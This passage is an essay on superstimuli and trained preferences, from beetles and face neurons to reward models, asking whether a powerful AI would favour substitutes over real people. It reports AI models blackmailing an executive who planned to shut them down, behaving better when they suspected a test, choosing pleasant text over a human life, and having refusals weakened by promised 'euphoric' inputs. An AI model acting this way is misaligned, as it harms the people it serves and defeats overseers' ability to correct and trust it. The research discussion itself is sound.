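The evidence from beetles is thinner. *Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) reports that males of a Western Australian species tried to mate with discarded beer bottles. Gwynne and Rentz attributed this to the bottles' colour and to small bumps in the glass that reflect light much as the beetle's pitted surface does. KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) quotes their account of a small test. They set four bottles on open ground, and two attracted beetles within half an hour. Six males mounted the bottles, and none left until the researchers removed it. One beetle had held on to its bottle while ants bit its genitals.

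Six beetles are enough to show that males sometimes try to mate with beer bottles, but not how often, since nobody counted the males that flew past. The test also did not offer a female as an alternative. In Live Science's interview with the two researchers, *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, one of them says that males lose little by such mistakes because sperm takes little to produce, and that he has never heard of a female making one. On this account, there was little selection for choosier males until people left bottles by the roadside, where ants could catch and kill the males on them.

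Animals sometimes prefer a substitute even when the real thing is available. Tinbergen reported that an oystercatcher, a wading bird, would try to sit on a giant model egg rather than its own. Among the other cases Ross-Smith lists, female widowbirds prefer males whose tails an experimenter has lengthened, and female least auklets prefer males with added crests, which males of their species don't naturally have. In the terms used here, the giant egg corresponds to an artefact and the altered males to edited people.

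These cases can't show how often animals prefer a substitute, however. Researchers publish superstimuli because they are surprising, and nobody keeps a list of the substitutes that animals ignored. Ross-Smith's work is useful partly because it includes failures, such as rods that were too thin and a long red bill that did worse than an ordinary one.

### What a contrast teaches

Some superstimuli come from learning rather than instinct. In 1959 the psychologist H. M. Hanson trained pigeons to peck for food at a disc lit by greenish light of 550 nanometres. Some of the birds also learned that pecking at a slightly longer wavelength, such as 560, brought nothing. When he tested them across a range of colours, the birds trained on 550 alone pecked most at 550. Those that had learned the contrast pecked most at about 540, a colour they had never been fed for pecking. Psychologists call this peak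 shift.

Stevenson (1966), in *Stimulus generalization*, found the same with 24 pigeons and a wider gap between the colours, rewarding responses at 550 nanometres but not at 574. Birds tested around the rewarded colour responded most at 538 and 544. Birds tested around the unrewarded colour responded least at 586, so the colour they avoided most had shifted too.

The usual explanation is that each colour activates a spread of overlapping units in the brain. Reward strengthens the units that respond to 550, and the lack of reward weakens those that respond to 560. Many units respond to both, so these end up with little strength. The units that gain most respond to 550 but hardly at all to 560, and they lie on the far side of 550. A simple formula, with made-up values for the spread and for the strength of the second term, reproduces the effect:

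attraction(*x*) = exp(−(*x* − 550)² / 450) − ½ exp(−(*x* − 560)² / 450)

The first term represents what the bird learned from the rewarded colour, and the second represents what it learned from the unrewarded one. Attraction is greatest at 550 with the first term alone and at about 545 with both. By 500 it has fallen almost to zero, because that colour is too unlike any that earned the bird food.

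A learner of this kind prefers a substitute that mildly exaggerates what it knows, and responds little to an extreme one. People often behave differently. Lee and Livesey (2018), in *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, trained volunteers to sort patterns of coloured circles into two categories, one with bluer and larger circles than the other. Volunteers who could apply a rule such as "bluer means this category" throughout the test did best on the most extreme patterns. Those whose rule worked on only half of the test trials showed the same pattern as the pigeons, doing best slightly beyond the training examples and worse after that. People seem to fall back on similarity when a rule is hard to use.

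Training an AI on good and bad conversations is a contrast of this sort. If developers reward warm replies and penalise cold ones, the AI's favourite conversation may well be warmer than any it has had. How much warmer depends on whether the AI generalises as pigeons do or has learned the rule that warmer is better, which has no upper limit. The second possibility is a reason to worry because language models are good at learning rules.

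The contrast could also be between people and artefacts, as in tests that a careful developer might run. This ought to push the AI's preference away from artefacts, and might push it past ordinary people towards people who are especially unlike machines, whatever the AI takes that to mean. Such an AI would not build dolls, but it might want to alter people. Nobody has tested this, and the shift may be too small to matter.

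Leaving out the contrast prevents overshooting, but the learner then discriminates poorly. *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* reports an experiment in which bees that never met an unrewarded colour responded broadly to colours around the rewarded one and learned only weakly to pick it out.

Peak shift cannot explain gull chicks' response to the striped rod, because chicks straight from an incubator had no training. Some researchers think innate and learned exaggeration are essentially the same. Even if they are, the chicks show that an animal can respond most strongly to an odd stimulus before it has learned anything.

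### Bear fat with honey

In Yudkowsky's version of the ice-cream argument, an alien knows that evolution gave people a liking for fat, sugar and salt. The alien might wrongly guess that people's favourite treat would be raw bear fat covered with honey and sprinkled with salt flakes. Liu (2025) pointed out in *I Ate Bear Fat to Prove a Point* that the example assumes bear fat is worse than ice cream, and tried the bear fat to check.

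A longer version of the post, *And it was surprisingly good*, gives the results. Liu bought a jar of rendered bear fat, to avoid the parasites in raw fat, and served it with honey, salt, bread and crackers at a gathering of bloggers. About ten people came and six filled in a survey. Three preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat and one gave both full marks. Each food's scores average 8.5 out of 10.

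The sample is tiny and very biased, as Liu says. The six people had chosen to try bear fat and stayed to rate it, they were comparing it with a memory of ice cream, and it came with expensive salt and local honey. One sceptical reply, apparently from Yudkowsky, pointed out that no supermarket sells it and guessed that some of his admirers were very keen to prove him wrong. Other readers replied that supermarkets don't sell it because bears are hard to farm.

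Readers then argued about whether an alien could have predicted ice cream. One thought it could work out most of the answer in five minutes. People were bound to mass-produce what they could farm, so they would use cream rather than bear fat, and plant sugar rather than honey. Cream is also easier to digest in quantity than pure fat, because its fat is already dispersed in water, and people have good reason to find raw bear disgusting. Others said that this is much easier to see with hindsight, and that the alien would need to know a great deal about mammals, parasites and digestion. We probably know less than that about a future superintelligence.

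Predicting which product will become popular is harder than predicting which tastes people will like. Someone who knew that humans like fat, sugar and salt could have predicted that they would enjoy bear fat with honey. The popularity of ice cream also depended on cows, refrigeration and a good deal of history. Gelato, milkshakes and frozen yoghurt sell too, so ice cream is one of several similar popular treats rather than a strange exception.

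For anyone worried about substitutes, how far the most preferred food is from the natural one matters more than whether the preference was predictable. Ice cream is fairly close, since it contains real fat and sugar and would nourish a starving forager. A calorie-free sweetener is further away, because it tastes sweet but provides no energy. If an AI's favourite companions resembled people as closely as ice cream resembles honeycomb, they might be real minds in an unusual arrangement. That would be no comfort to the people they replaced, but it would be a different outcome from a planet of mannequins, which are more like the sweetener.

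### Sugar against sweetener

Mice can tell sugar from an artificial sweetener, though not by taste. *Learning of food preferences*, a review, describes an experiment that Tan and colleagues published in 2020. They gave mice two bottles for 48 hours, one with glucose and the other with the sweetener acesulfame K. The mice drank similar amounts from each at first, but by the end they strongly preferred the glucose.

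The signal comes from the gut, where sugar activates fibres of the vagus nerve, which runs to the brainstem. The sweetener does not activate the same brainstem cells. According to *Sweet Taste Is Complex*, another review, silencing either the nerve fibres or the brainstem cells stopped mice from developing the preference for sugar but left their liking for sweetness intact. So a mouse has a quick sensor, taste, that the sweetener can fool, and a slower one in the gut that corrects it. *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell* traces the slower signal to particular cells in the lining of the gut.

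MDG, a synthetic relative of glucose, also activates the slower sensor, the one in the gut, although the body can't use it as fuel. In the bottle tests, mice came to prefer MDG to the sweetener much as they did glucose. But the body also seems to detect whether it can use a sugar as fuel. *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing* reports that mice much preferred flavours paired with glucose infused into the stomach to flavours paired with MDG. Glucose in the vein from the gut to the liver also raised dopamine in the brain's reward circuits, while MDG there did not.

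The vagus nerve's role is unsettled, since in several older studies cutting branches of it did not stop animals from learning to prefer flavours paired with glucose. It is also unclear how much of the animal research applies to people, who buy a great many diet drinks. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* warns that the rodent findings do not establish what drives children's food choices.

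Even so, this is the best animal evidence that a response can resist a substitute, and it suggests how an AI's regard for people might too. The AI would need a way to detect what a companion really is, beyond how it looks and talks, and what it detects would have to affect what it wants. MDG shows why this is difficult, since each check relies on one more correlate. A mouse cannot invent a chemical to get round a check, but a superintelligence might. Checks do become harder to cheat as they get closer to the real target. Anything that passed a perfect test for being a person would be a person, though not necessarily one of the people now alive.

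### Babies, companions and machines

People respond to exaggerated features much as gulls do. In *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception and Motivation for Caretaking in Adults* (2009), Glocker and colleagues altered photographs of babies to make babyish features, such as large eyes and a round face, more or less pronounced. The 122 students who saw the pictures rated the exaggerated faces cuter and said they felt more like looking after those babies. Pets and dolls evoke the same response. But the students only rated pictures, and none had to give up one baby to get another.

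Parents in a maternity ward do not ask to swap their baby for a cuter one, though there is usually one a few cots away. In a French case that reached the courts in 2015, two families had learned that a clinic near Cannes had mixed up their daughters at birth, about ten years earlier. Both families kept the girls they had raised instead of taking back their genetic children, so neither genetic fitness nor a set of appealing features explains their attachment. This is one case, but it fits what most parents would say.

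Artificial companions are a more direct test, and the results so far are mixed. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, surveyed 1,060 teenagers for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025). Nearly three-quarters had tried an AI companion. About a third of these users found talking to one at least as satisfying as talking to friends, but 80 per cent of users still spent more time with their friends, so for most of them the companions added to friendships rather than replacing them.

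*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports less reassuring results from a four-week trial with 981 adults. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and to socialise less. The researchers randomly assigned the kinds of chatbot and conversation, but not the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more. Both studies also involved companions far from the best that anyone could build, so they can't show what people would do with much better ones.

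The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, and he expected them to refuse it. In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), Weijers found that 84 per cent of the people he asked said they would turn the machine down.

People who refuse to enter an experience machine may be objecting to the change more than to the unreality. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), De Brigard told students that they were already in such a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. When he said nothing about their real lives, 46 per cent chose to stay. When he said they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, 87 per cent did. When he said they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, half chose to leave. Each group had only about two dozen students.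 Weijers also tried to remove the effect of familiarity, by asking about a stranger's life instead of the reader's own, and the answers were split almost evenly.

So people seem to value reality, but many will give it up in exchange for enough of something else. In terms of the earlier examples, their realness weight is above zero but well short of unlimited. However, these surveys only covered people's own experiences. Someone who would happily spend life in the machine might still be horrified at the idea of swapping their children for convincing copies.

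### What made a response easy to capture

Where responses transferred to artefacts, the animals relied on a few cues they could pick up in seconds, such as stripes, a glint of brown or the speed of a call. This makes sense for an animal that must act at once and has never met a fake, but it also means that a fake only has to reproduce those few cues. The parents near Cannes had lived with a particular child for ten years, and simple cues like these can't substitute for that history.

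Animals stayed with a substitute when they got no feedback that it was the wrong choice. The beetles got none from the bottle and stayed on it until somebody pulled them off, and an oystercatcher on a giant egg would have to wait weeks to find out that it wasn't going to hatch. The mice got feedback within two days, and gull chicks in the nest got it from the parents that fed them.

Either kind of protection also evolves only if past mistakes did enough harm. A mouse that could not tell food from flavour would have starved, while a male beetle that courted the wrong object lost only a little time. AI training has so far been more like the beetle's case, because an AI that cared only about warm conversation would have done just as well in training.

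## Where the peaks lie in neurons, image models and language models

An animal can only choose among the substitutes that a researcher thinks of making. With a single brain cell or an artificial network, a computer can search for the input that produces the strongest response, and the researcher can then check whether that input is the real thing. These searches are the most direct evidence about where a learned response peaks. But a brain cell or an image classifier has no preferences, so the search finds the peak of a detector, which may differ from the peak of a preference.

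### Pictures that excite face neurons

Monkeys have face neurons, cells in the inferior temporal cortex (a part of the brain involved in vision) that fire more for faces than for other objects. Neuroscientists disagree about whether these cells respond to faces as such or to visual features that faces tend to have. In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) looked for non-face pictures that would excite these cells as much as a face does.

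Their program, XDream, uses a process like breeding to find images that excite a neuron, without needing a theory of what the neuron responds to. A network that can draw a huge variety of images starts with noise. A macaque looks at the images while an electrode records how fast a neuron, or a small group of neurons, fires in response to each. The program keeps the images that produce the fastest firing, varies them to make a new batch, and repeats the process.

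Bardon and colleagues counted a cell as a face neuron if

(*r*<sub>face</sub> − *r*<sub>other</sub>) / (*r*<sub>face</sub> + *r*<sub>other</sub>) > 0.5

where each *r* is the cell's average firing rate above its resting level. A cell that fires three times as fast for faces as for other objects scores exactly 0.5. Overall, the evolved images excited such cells about as much as photographs of faces did. One neuron fired 26 times a second above its resting rate for human faces, 18 for monkey faces and 64 for the images evolved to suit it.

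Paid volunteers then viewed each image online for a fifth of a second. Some rated how face-like it was on a scale from 1 to 5, and others said whether it contained a face.

| Image | Average "faceness" | Share of answers that it contained a face |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 4.9 | 94% |
| Faces redrawn by XDream's image generator | 3.1 | 84% |
| Images evolved for face neurons | 1.6 | 19% |
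| Images evolved for other neurons | 1.4 | 11% |
| Photographs of other objects | 1.2 | 5% |

The redrawn faces show that the generator can produce a recognisable face, so its crude style doesn't explain the low ratings. When volunteers described the images evolved for face neurons in one word, they most often chose "monkey", and only about 4 per cent of the answers were "face".

Both sides of the argument about substitutes can use this result. Face neurons fired more for natural pictures that were more face-like, even when none of the pictures showed a face. That relationship broke down among evolved images. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly expect an AI's regard for people to track the right thing in ordinary cases but stop tracking it under a determined search.

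On the other hand, although real faces are not the peak for these cells, the search usually found nothing much better. If an artefact could only match a person's warmth, any realness weight above zero would make the AI prefer the person. The search may have missed better images, because the experimenters could record from a neuron for only a limited time and the generator cannot draw photorealistic images. For the neuron that fired 64 times a second, the search had already found images about two and a half times as exciting as a human face.

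Bardon and colleagues point out that they recorded from monkeys but asked humans what the images looked like, so a monkey might see a face where people do not. They also studied single neurons and small groups, whereas the brain may represent a face through the combined activity of many cells. The second caveat matters more for the analogy with AI, because a monkey's treatment of its companions presumably depends on many cells, as well as on voices, smells and memories, so an image that strongly activates one cell need not fool the monkey.

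### Static that a network calls a robin

In 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune ran a similar search on image classifiers, networks trained to name what a picture shows. Their paper, *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled*, includes images that look like television static to a person but that a network labelled as a robin or a cheetah with more than 99 per cent confidence. These peaks were much further from the real thing than the face neurons' peaks, because the static did not resemble either animal.

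Adversarial examples are a related failure that starts from an ordinary picture. Zack Davis's *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) explains that the mathematics used in training to reduce a network's error can also be used to find pixel changes that increase it. These changes can be too small for a person to notice, yet the network may give a nonsensical answer with high confidence. Davis worries that people think they have taught a network to recognise birds when it has learned a strange set of images that includes many obvious non-birds and leaves out many obvious birds.

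An image made to fool one network often fools others too, sometimes into giving the same wrong answer. This doesn't fit well with the explanation that sloppy training leaves each network with random quirks.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the networks are responding to real patterns that people don't notice. They trained a new network entirely on altered pictures, such as pictures of birds changed so that another network classified them as bicycles, and labeled those pictures "bicycle". The new network did well on ordinary photographs, so the invisible alterations must have carried real information about bicycles. On this account, the original network made no mistake by the standard its trainers set, because fine patterns went along with bicycles in the training pictures and nothing in the training favored wheels and handlebars over those patterns. The patterns are the kind of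 correlates that the argument about substitutes requires.

An experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues suggests that imprecise learning may also contribute. They trained a network to tell which of two spheres a point was on. The spheres had far more than three dimensions, and one was inside the other, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After a million training examples, the network made no errors on ten million test points, but its boundary was in the wrong place in most directions. A deliberate search could still find points on each sphere that the network assigned to the other. A person would have needed far fewer examples to notice that every point was at a distance of either 1 or 1.3 from the centre. An AI could have errors of the same kind despite a long record of kindness to ordinary users.

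### Training against the attacker

The main defence is to attack the network during training. Aleksander Madry and colleagues expressed the aim as a contest:

minimise over θ: average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

Here θ is the network's parameters, *x* is a picture, *y* is its correct label and δ is a change no larger than ε. The attacker looks for the change that causes the biggest error, and training then adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. This generally requires a larger network than ordinary classification.

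Madry and colleagues tried it on handwritten digits. Their trained classifier resisted attacks until the attacker could make fairly large changes, and many of those changes made sense to a person. For example, the attacker would erase part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4. Some odd specks remained, and the researchers warned that other kinds of attack could still work.

Shibani Santurkar and colleagues then used such a classifier to generate pictures. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), they started from blurry random images and adjusted the pixels to raise the classifier's score for a category such as dogs. This produced recognisable dogs, whereas the same method with an ordinary classifier tends to produce something closer to static. The result is about as close as anyone has come to passing the test that Soares set in his dispute with Grace, although the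 search covered only a small part of the space of possible images.

Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo found that people share some of these networks' weak points. They trained classifiers to withstand alterations of up to 10 on a scale where two ordinary photographs typically differ by about 130, then used them to design alterations of up to 30. These alterations changed what people said they saw when they looked at the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, whereas random alterations of the same size made no difference. After this training, the networks recognized animals similarly enough to people for the same alterations to work on both.

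Davis treats this as evidence in an old dispute. In 2018 Yudkowsky predicted that networks trained by gradient descent would always have "squiggles", strange inputs that a powerful intelligence could find and exploit, and that more computing power would not remove them. Christiano thought adversarial training would probably work for pictures if the network had enough capacity and data. Davis, who calls himself inexpert, thinks the work by Gaziv and colleagues is a clue in Christiano's favour, which seems right for pictures.

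It is much less clear that adversarial training would work for an AI's regard for people. A reader of Davis's essay pointed out that trainers must define the attacks to defend against and the right answer for each one. With pictures, they can assume that a slightly altered cat is still a cat. They can't make a similar assumption about changes to the world, since a tiny physical change can kill someone while a huge one may only move some rocks. Trainers could ask people to judge each case, but that would be slow and expensive, and people can be fooled too. The reader suspected that adversarial training patches symptoms. Another reader replied that one of the symptoms, an excessive reliance on fine detail, had faded in larger models. A third asked whether this was due to size or to deliberate correction by researchers.

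Adversarial training moves the peak from static to a lifelike image. But even if it succeeded completely, the classifier would still receive only pixels, so it could not score a real dog in front of the camera above a perfect forgery. A similar improvement in an AI that cared about people might rule out molecular smiley-faces but not convincing artificial companions, because the realness weight, *k*, could stay at zero.

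### The highest-scoring word

Language models get much of their regard for people from reward models, separate models that predict which answers people will prefer. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten openly available reward models. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every possible one-token answer. A token is a unit of text, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The models' vocabularies ran from about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, few enough to try them all, so this search, unusually, was certain to find the peak.

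The top answers were mostly ones that a person might give. One two-billion-parameter reward model gave its highest scores to "love", "felicity", "wonder" and "hope". It also gave a high score to "sonder", a word that a writer coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. A three-billion-parameter model from the same developer ranked "freedom" first. It ranked ".life", which looks like a scrap of code or a web address, sixth, ahead of "imagination".

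The lowest-scoring answers are more troubling. The smaller model gave its lowest scores mostly to violence and slurs, and the larger model to fragments of computer code. But the larger model also scored "homosexuals" below "jihadists", and other ordinary words for minority groups scored low too. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear disproportionately in training examples that people rejected as hateful. If so, the models learned to mark down mentions of the people who suffer abuse, because those mentions correlate with abuse. An assistant trained with these scores could pick up the same bias. This error counts against real people even though no artificial substitute is involved.

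The sensible top answers are only mildly reassuring, because one-token answers leave little room for anything strange. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>51</sup> possible ten-token answers, too many to try. Christian and colleagues also searched longer answers, using gradients to choose which tokens to swap, and report similar biases. A high score for the word "love" also doesn't show whether the model would score loving relationships above imitations of them.

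The ten models also often disagreed, even when they came from the same developer and had similar training. AIs that pursued different models' peaks would therefore aim for different things. Soares expects trained preferences to vary in such arbitrary ways, although these models mostly differed over things that people also value.

### What an assistant says it likes best

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), a project by Richard Ren and colleagues, searched for the inputs that language models themselves prefer. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, describes how they measured preferences. They gave a model transcripts of two conversations, laid out as though it had taken part in both, and asked which had made it happier or less sad. After many such comparisons, they gave each conversation an average score μ and a spread σ, so that

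chance of choosing A over B = Φ( (μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>) / √(σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>²) )

The function Φ turns the gap between the scores into a probability. It gives 50 per cent when the gap is zero and about 84 per cent when the gap equals the combined spread. The choices were reasonably consistent across 56 models, and more consistent in the larger ones.

The scale has a zero point that separates conversations the models rate as good from those they rate as bad. Positive personal reflection scored +2.30 and creative or intellectual work +1.32. Playing a romantic partner scored −0.29, a user in crisis −1.34, and an attempt to talk the model out of its safety rules −1.63. An AI that chose its company by this scale would prefer contented users to desperate ones, and could improve its score by making people more cheerful or replacing them. But asking which conversation was more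 pleasant does not show whom the model cares about. A paramedic might say that a quiet shift made her happier than a bad accident, and she would still go to the accident.

The researchers then searched for inputs with the highest possible scores, which they call euphorics. For text, they used reinforcement learning to write passages that a model would choose over the alternatives. One passage, optimised for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, describes sunlight through leaves, children laughing nearby, fresh bread, good friends and a loved one's hand. In contrived settings, models chose the euphoric text over saving a human life. According to the Center for AI Safety's *New Research on AI Wellbeing*, models also preferred inputs about cosy afternoons to curing cancer.

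For images, the researchers adjusted the pixels directly by gradient descent. The results look like noise to people, but models described them as kittens and baby pandas, or as a smiling woman holding a laughing baby. So some models tested in 2026 still had the weakness that Nguyen and colleagues demonstrated in 2015, even though they can describe ordinary pictures very well.

The two searches seem to have exposed different faults. In the image search, the model misidentified what it was shown. If it prefers pictures of happy mothers and mistakes another image for one, its preference is fairly human and the fault is in its perception. Better perception would fix this, and Yudkowsky agreed long ago that a superintelligence could tell a smiley-face from a face. The text search involved no such mistake. The models were choosing between a pleasant description and a life, as the text made clear,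 and they chose the description, which was full of people who didn't exist. A capable AI that acted on that preference would be the kind that the argument about substitutes predicts.

There are good reasons to doubt that it would. The models were answering a question in a prompt, and nobody lived or died because of their answer. Williams argues that tests like these do not separate something like pleasure from a judgement about value, an ordinary preference or role-play. Whether the models feel pleasure doesn't affect whether they would choose substitutes, but whether they are playing a role does. In an interview for *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026), the philosopher Jeff Sebo makes a similar point, that the system may be representing what a helpful assistant would feel. A model playing a character who loves cosy afternoons might give the same answers but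 act differently when it had real work to do.

Some of the project's results go beyond opinions about hypothetical cases. Gioino reports that the researchers let a model choose repeatedly among several options, one of which delivered a euphoric input, and it came to choose that option most of the time. When the researchers promised more euphorics, models that had already been exposed to them were also more willing to comply with requests they would normally refuse. This is evidence that an optimised input can affect what a model does. It is also a warning for anyone who relies on an AI's refusals, since the promise of more euphorics weakened them here.

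### Human writing and machine writing

Other experiments have tested whether language models favour their own kind. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) adapted a method that economists use to study discrimination in hiring. They had language models write new descriptions of products and scientific papers, then asked models to choose between items described by a person and items described by a machine, without telling them who had written each description. A version published in 2025 added film summaries and used five models as both writers and choosers.

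In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) rebuilt the published results from the researchers' records of 21,828 valid choices. The models each chose products with descriptions by GPT-4 between 77 and 95 per cent of the time, while human judges chose them 36 per cent of the time. The bias is harder to establish for scientific papers, because the research assistants in the 2024 version also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, choosing them 60 per cent of the time, so GPT-4 may have written better abstracts.

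Such choices are also noisy. In one comparison, a model picked whichever product description came first 92 per cent of the time. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, so this habit mostly hides a preference rather than creating one. But a model forced to pick A or B will pick one even if it has no preference.

Żatuchin tested whether models favour their own writing. After adjusting for the general appeal of each writer's text and each chooser's overall preference for machine writing, models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected. The 95 per cent interval runs from −0.8 to 4.6 points, so the true figure could be zero. The test would very probably have detected an effect of 5 points. Żatuchin also cites Wataoka and colleagues, who found that models judging text give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, regardless of who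 wrote it.

So the models in these experiments seem to prefer a style of writing, with no detectable bias toward themselves. That resembles a learned regard with no realness weight, because a person who wrote in the same style would presumably benefit as much as a machine. But the models had to recommend a product or a paper, and whether a human wrote its description was irrelevant to that task, so their choices don't show that they prefer machines to people.

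Models may also be biased towards AI as a subject. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that models often recommended AI when people asked for advice about careers, studies or investments. Models also predicted a salary about 10 per cent higher when a job's title was changed to an AI-related one and every other detail stayed the same. This bias could distort a lot of advice, but a high opinion of AI careers is weak evidence that a model would prefer AIs to people.

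In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues compared the interests of humans and AIs more directly. They asked models to choose between short descriptions of states of the world and fitted a score to each description. They then varied the quantities to find exchange rates, such as how many of one good outcome a model would accept in place of another. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of some other AIs above that of some humans.

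If those scores guided the model's actions, this would be bad news, since it suggests that people do not automatically come first. But developers train chatbots mainly to help the user, and hardly ever to weigh one being's wellbeing against another's. The answers may reflect science fiction, stray associations or the wording of the options. The models also had to pick an option, where a person might first have asked what GPT-4o's wellbeing meant. I think the results are evidence that ordinary training does not control such comparisons well, and much weaker evidence of what an AI would do with power.

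### Whether it matters to a model that someone is real

A realness weight can only protect people if the model keeps track of who is real and this affects what it does. Williams describes a relevant 2026 study of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic. They collected stories about characters feeling one of 171 emotions and recorded the model's internal activity as it read them. They then used the recordings to calculate a direction in that activity for each emotion, such as fear or joy.

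The model used different directions for the speaker's emotions and the other party's, but Sofroniew and colleagues found no significant sign of separate directions for humans and for the assistant. The model reused the same ones for the user, itself, characters it was playing and people in stories. These directions therefore represent a frightened user much as they represent a frightened character in a novel, though the model might still record elsewhere that the user is real. When the researchers strengthened the direction for "loving", the model flattered people more, so making a model warmer doesn't necessarily make it better for them.

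Evidence about conduct comes from tests in which a model says whether it thinks the situation is real. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put models in charge of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair, and many models tried to blackmail him. The researchers then told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed him in 55.1 per cent of runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of runs where it said it was being tested.

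If the model had cared mainly about whether a real person would get hurt, it should have behaved better, not worse, when it believed that the executive existed. It may have behaved well in supposed tests because it expected researchers to be watching. But nobody assigned the beliefs at random, so they may not have caused the difference. The model may have been more likely to take the story seriously in runs where it was already leaning towards blackmail. Anthropic later reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that suppressing internal signals connected with recognising tests made misbehaviour more common in some cases. Believing that a situation is a test therefore seems to affect the model's behaviour, but these experiments don't show whether that is because it thinks nobody real is involved or because it thinks somebody is checking.

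Training increasingly includes simulated people. Moonshot AI's 2025 technical report on its Kimi K2 model, for example, describes generating practice conversations with simulated users who had different personalities and ways of talking. Such users appeal to developers because they are cheap and never get tired. Developers rarely publish what share of training these users account for, so outsiders can't say how common they are across the industry.

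The share of simulated users affects how quickly rewarding a model equally for simulated and real users would reduce the weight it gives to realness. In an invented example, a learner can tell who is real and predicts its reward from two features, realness and warmth, with every partner equally warm. It first divides the credit evenly between the two features, then corrects this as it earns the full reward with simulated users too. The correction takes about 400 times as long as the initial learning when 1 per cent of users are simulated, about 38 times as long when 10 per cent are, and about 7 times as long when half are. A few simulated users might therefore do little damage in a short training run, while a large share could quickly teach a model that it makes no difference whether a user is real.

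None of these experiments, from the face neurons to the blackmail scenario, gave a capable agent a choice between keeping people and replacing them with something it might like better. The closest was the one in which models preferred a pleasant passage to a human life, but those models only picked A or B, and their answers could not affect whether anyone lived or died.

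## What would make real people the maximum

Nobody has yet seen a capable AI with the power to replace people, so we have to work out what would stop it through argument and arithmetic. Philosophers have worked on a similar question about love. If people love one another for their good qualities, why don't they replace their friends and partners with others who have more of those qualities?

### Why lovers don't trade up

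Kreft (2022) notes in *Irreplaceability and the Desire-Account of Love* that lovers take each other to be irreplaceable, even by someone with better qualities. *What Is this Thing Called Love?* contrasts love with liking a brand of chocolate. Someone who switches to a better brand may still have truly liked the old one. But suppose a person in love praises the beloved's beauty, wit, charm and intelligence, and a friend offers to introduce somebody with more of all these. If the person cheerfully accepted, we would wonder whether they had been in love at all.

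The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this as a worry about fungibility. Something is fungible if a similar thing can replace it without loss, as two five-dollar bills can replace a ten. One answer is that suitable replacements for a beloved are too rare to worry about. Bagley, in *(The varieties of) love in contemporary Anglophone philosophy*, gives the example of a partner who is passionate about board games, has your favourite kind of wit and looks a bit like your celebrity crush. Velleman, in *Love as a Moral Emotion*, objects that rarity only makes the beloved like the one applicant who fits a very specific job description. The objection matters more for an AI than for a human lover, since an AI that could build people to order could always make a suitable replacement.

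Robert Nozick, the inventor of the experience machine, gave a different answer in 1989. He thought that lovers form a "we" and come to see it as an extended self, so switching to a better partner would mean destroying part of oneself. For this to keep an AI from replacing people, it would have to see its life with them in the same way. The philosopher Neera Badhwar objected that such a lover could never stop loving, whoever the beloved turned into, which sounds more like addiction. People who depended on an AI might be glad of such a lasting attachment, but might also find that it wouldn't let them leave.

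Niko Kolodny, whose view Bagley discusses, thinks the relationship itself is the reason for love. Parents have a reason to love their own children that doesn't apply to the cleverer child next door. Kolodny imagines waking up to find that your child or closest friend means nothing to you, although neither of you has changed. He says you would feel that something had gone wrong with you.

A shared history is hard to fake. However charming an artefact built tomorrow is, it can't be the person the AI helped through an illness last year. An AI attached to people through shared history, the kind of attachment Kolodny describes, would therefore reject both dolls and newly made beings as substitutes.

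Bagley thinks Kolodny is right about some kinds of love and wrong about others, because people want their friends to like them for what they are like. Parents at school recitals do not listen as connoisseurs, he says, and we would feel patronised if our friends listened to us the same way. But the parent is a fairly good model for an AI, since no parent offers to exchange a child who plays badly for a better violinist. The encyclopedia also discusses why having loved someone in the past should justify loving them now. Philosophers who want love to be rational need an answer, but an AI's attachment could protect people even if nothing justified it.

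It is less clear that training would produce this kind of attachment. Harry Frankfurt, another philosopher Bagley quotes, contrasts love with charity. For someone eager to help the poor, "any sick or poor person will do", whereas a lover cares about one person in particular. A chatbot that meets millions of users and forgets most of them has had much more practice at helping whoever comes along than at caring about particular people. Developers could give an AI a lasting memory of particular people and reward it for staying with them when easier company is available. But it would still have no history with most of the eight billion people alive, or with anybody not yet born. An AI attached only to people alive now might look after them devotedly but not care whether there was another generation.

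### If realness multiplies warmth

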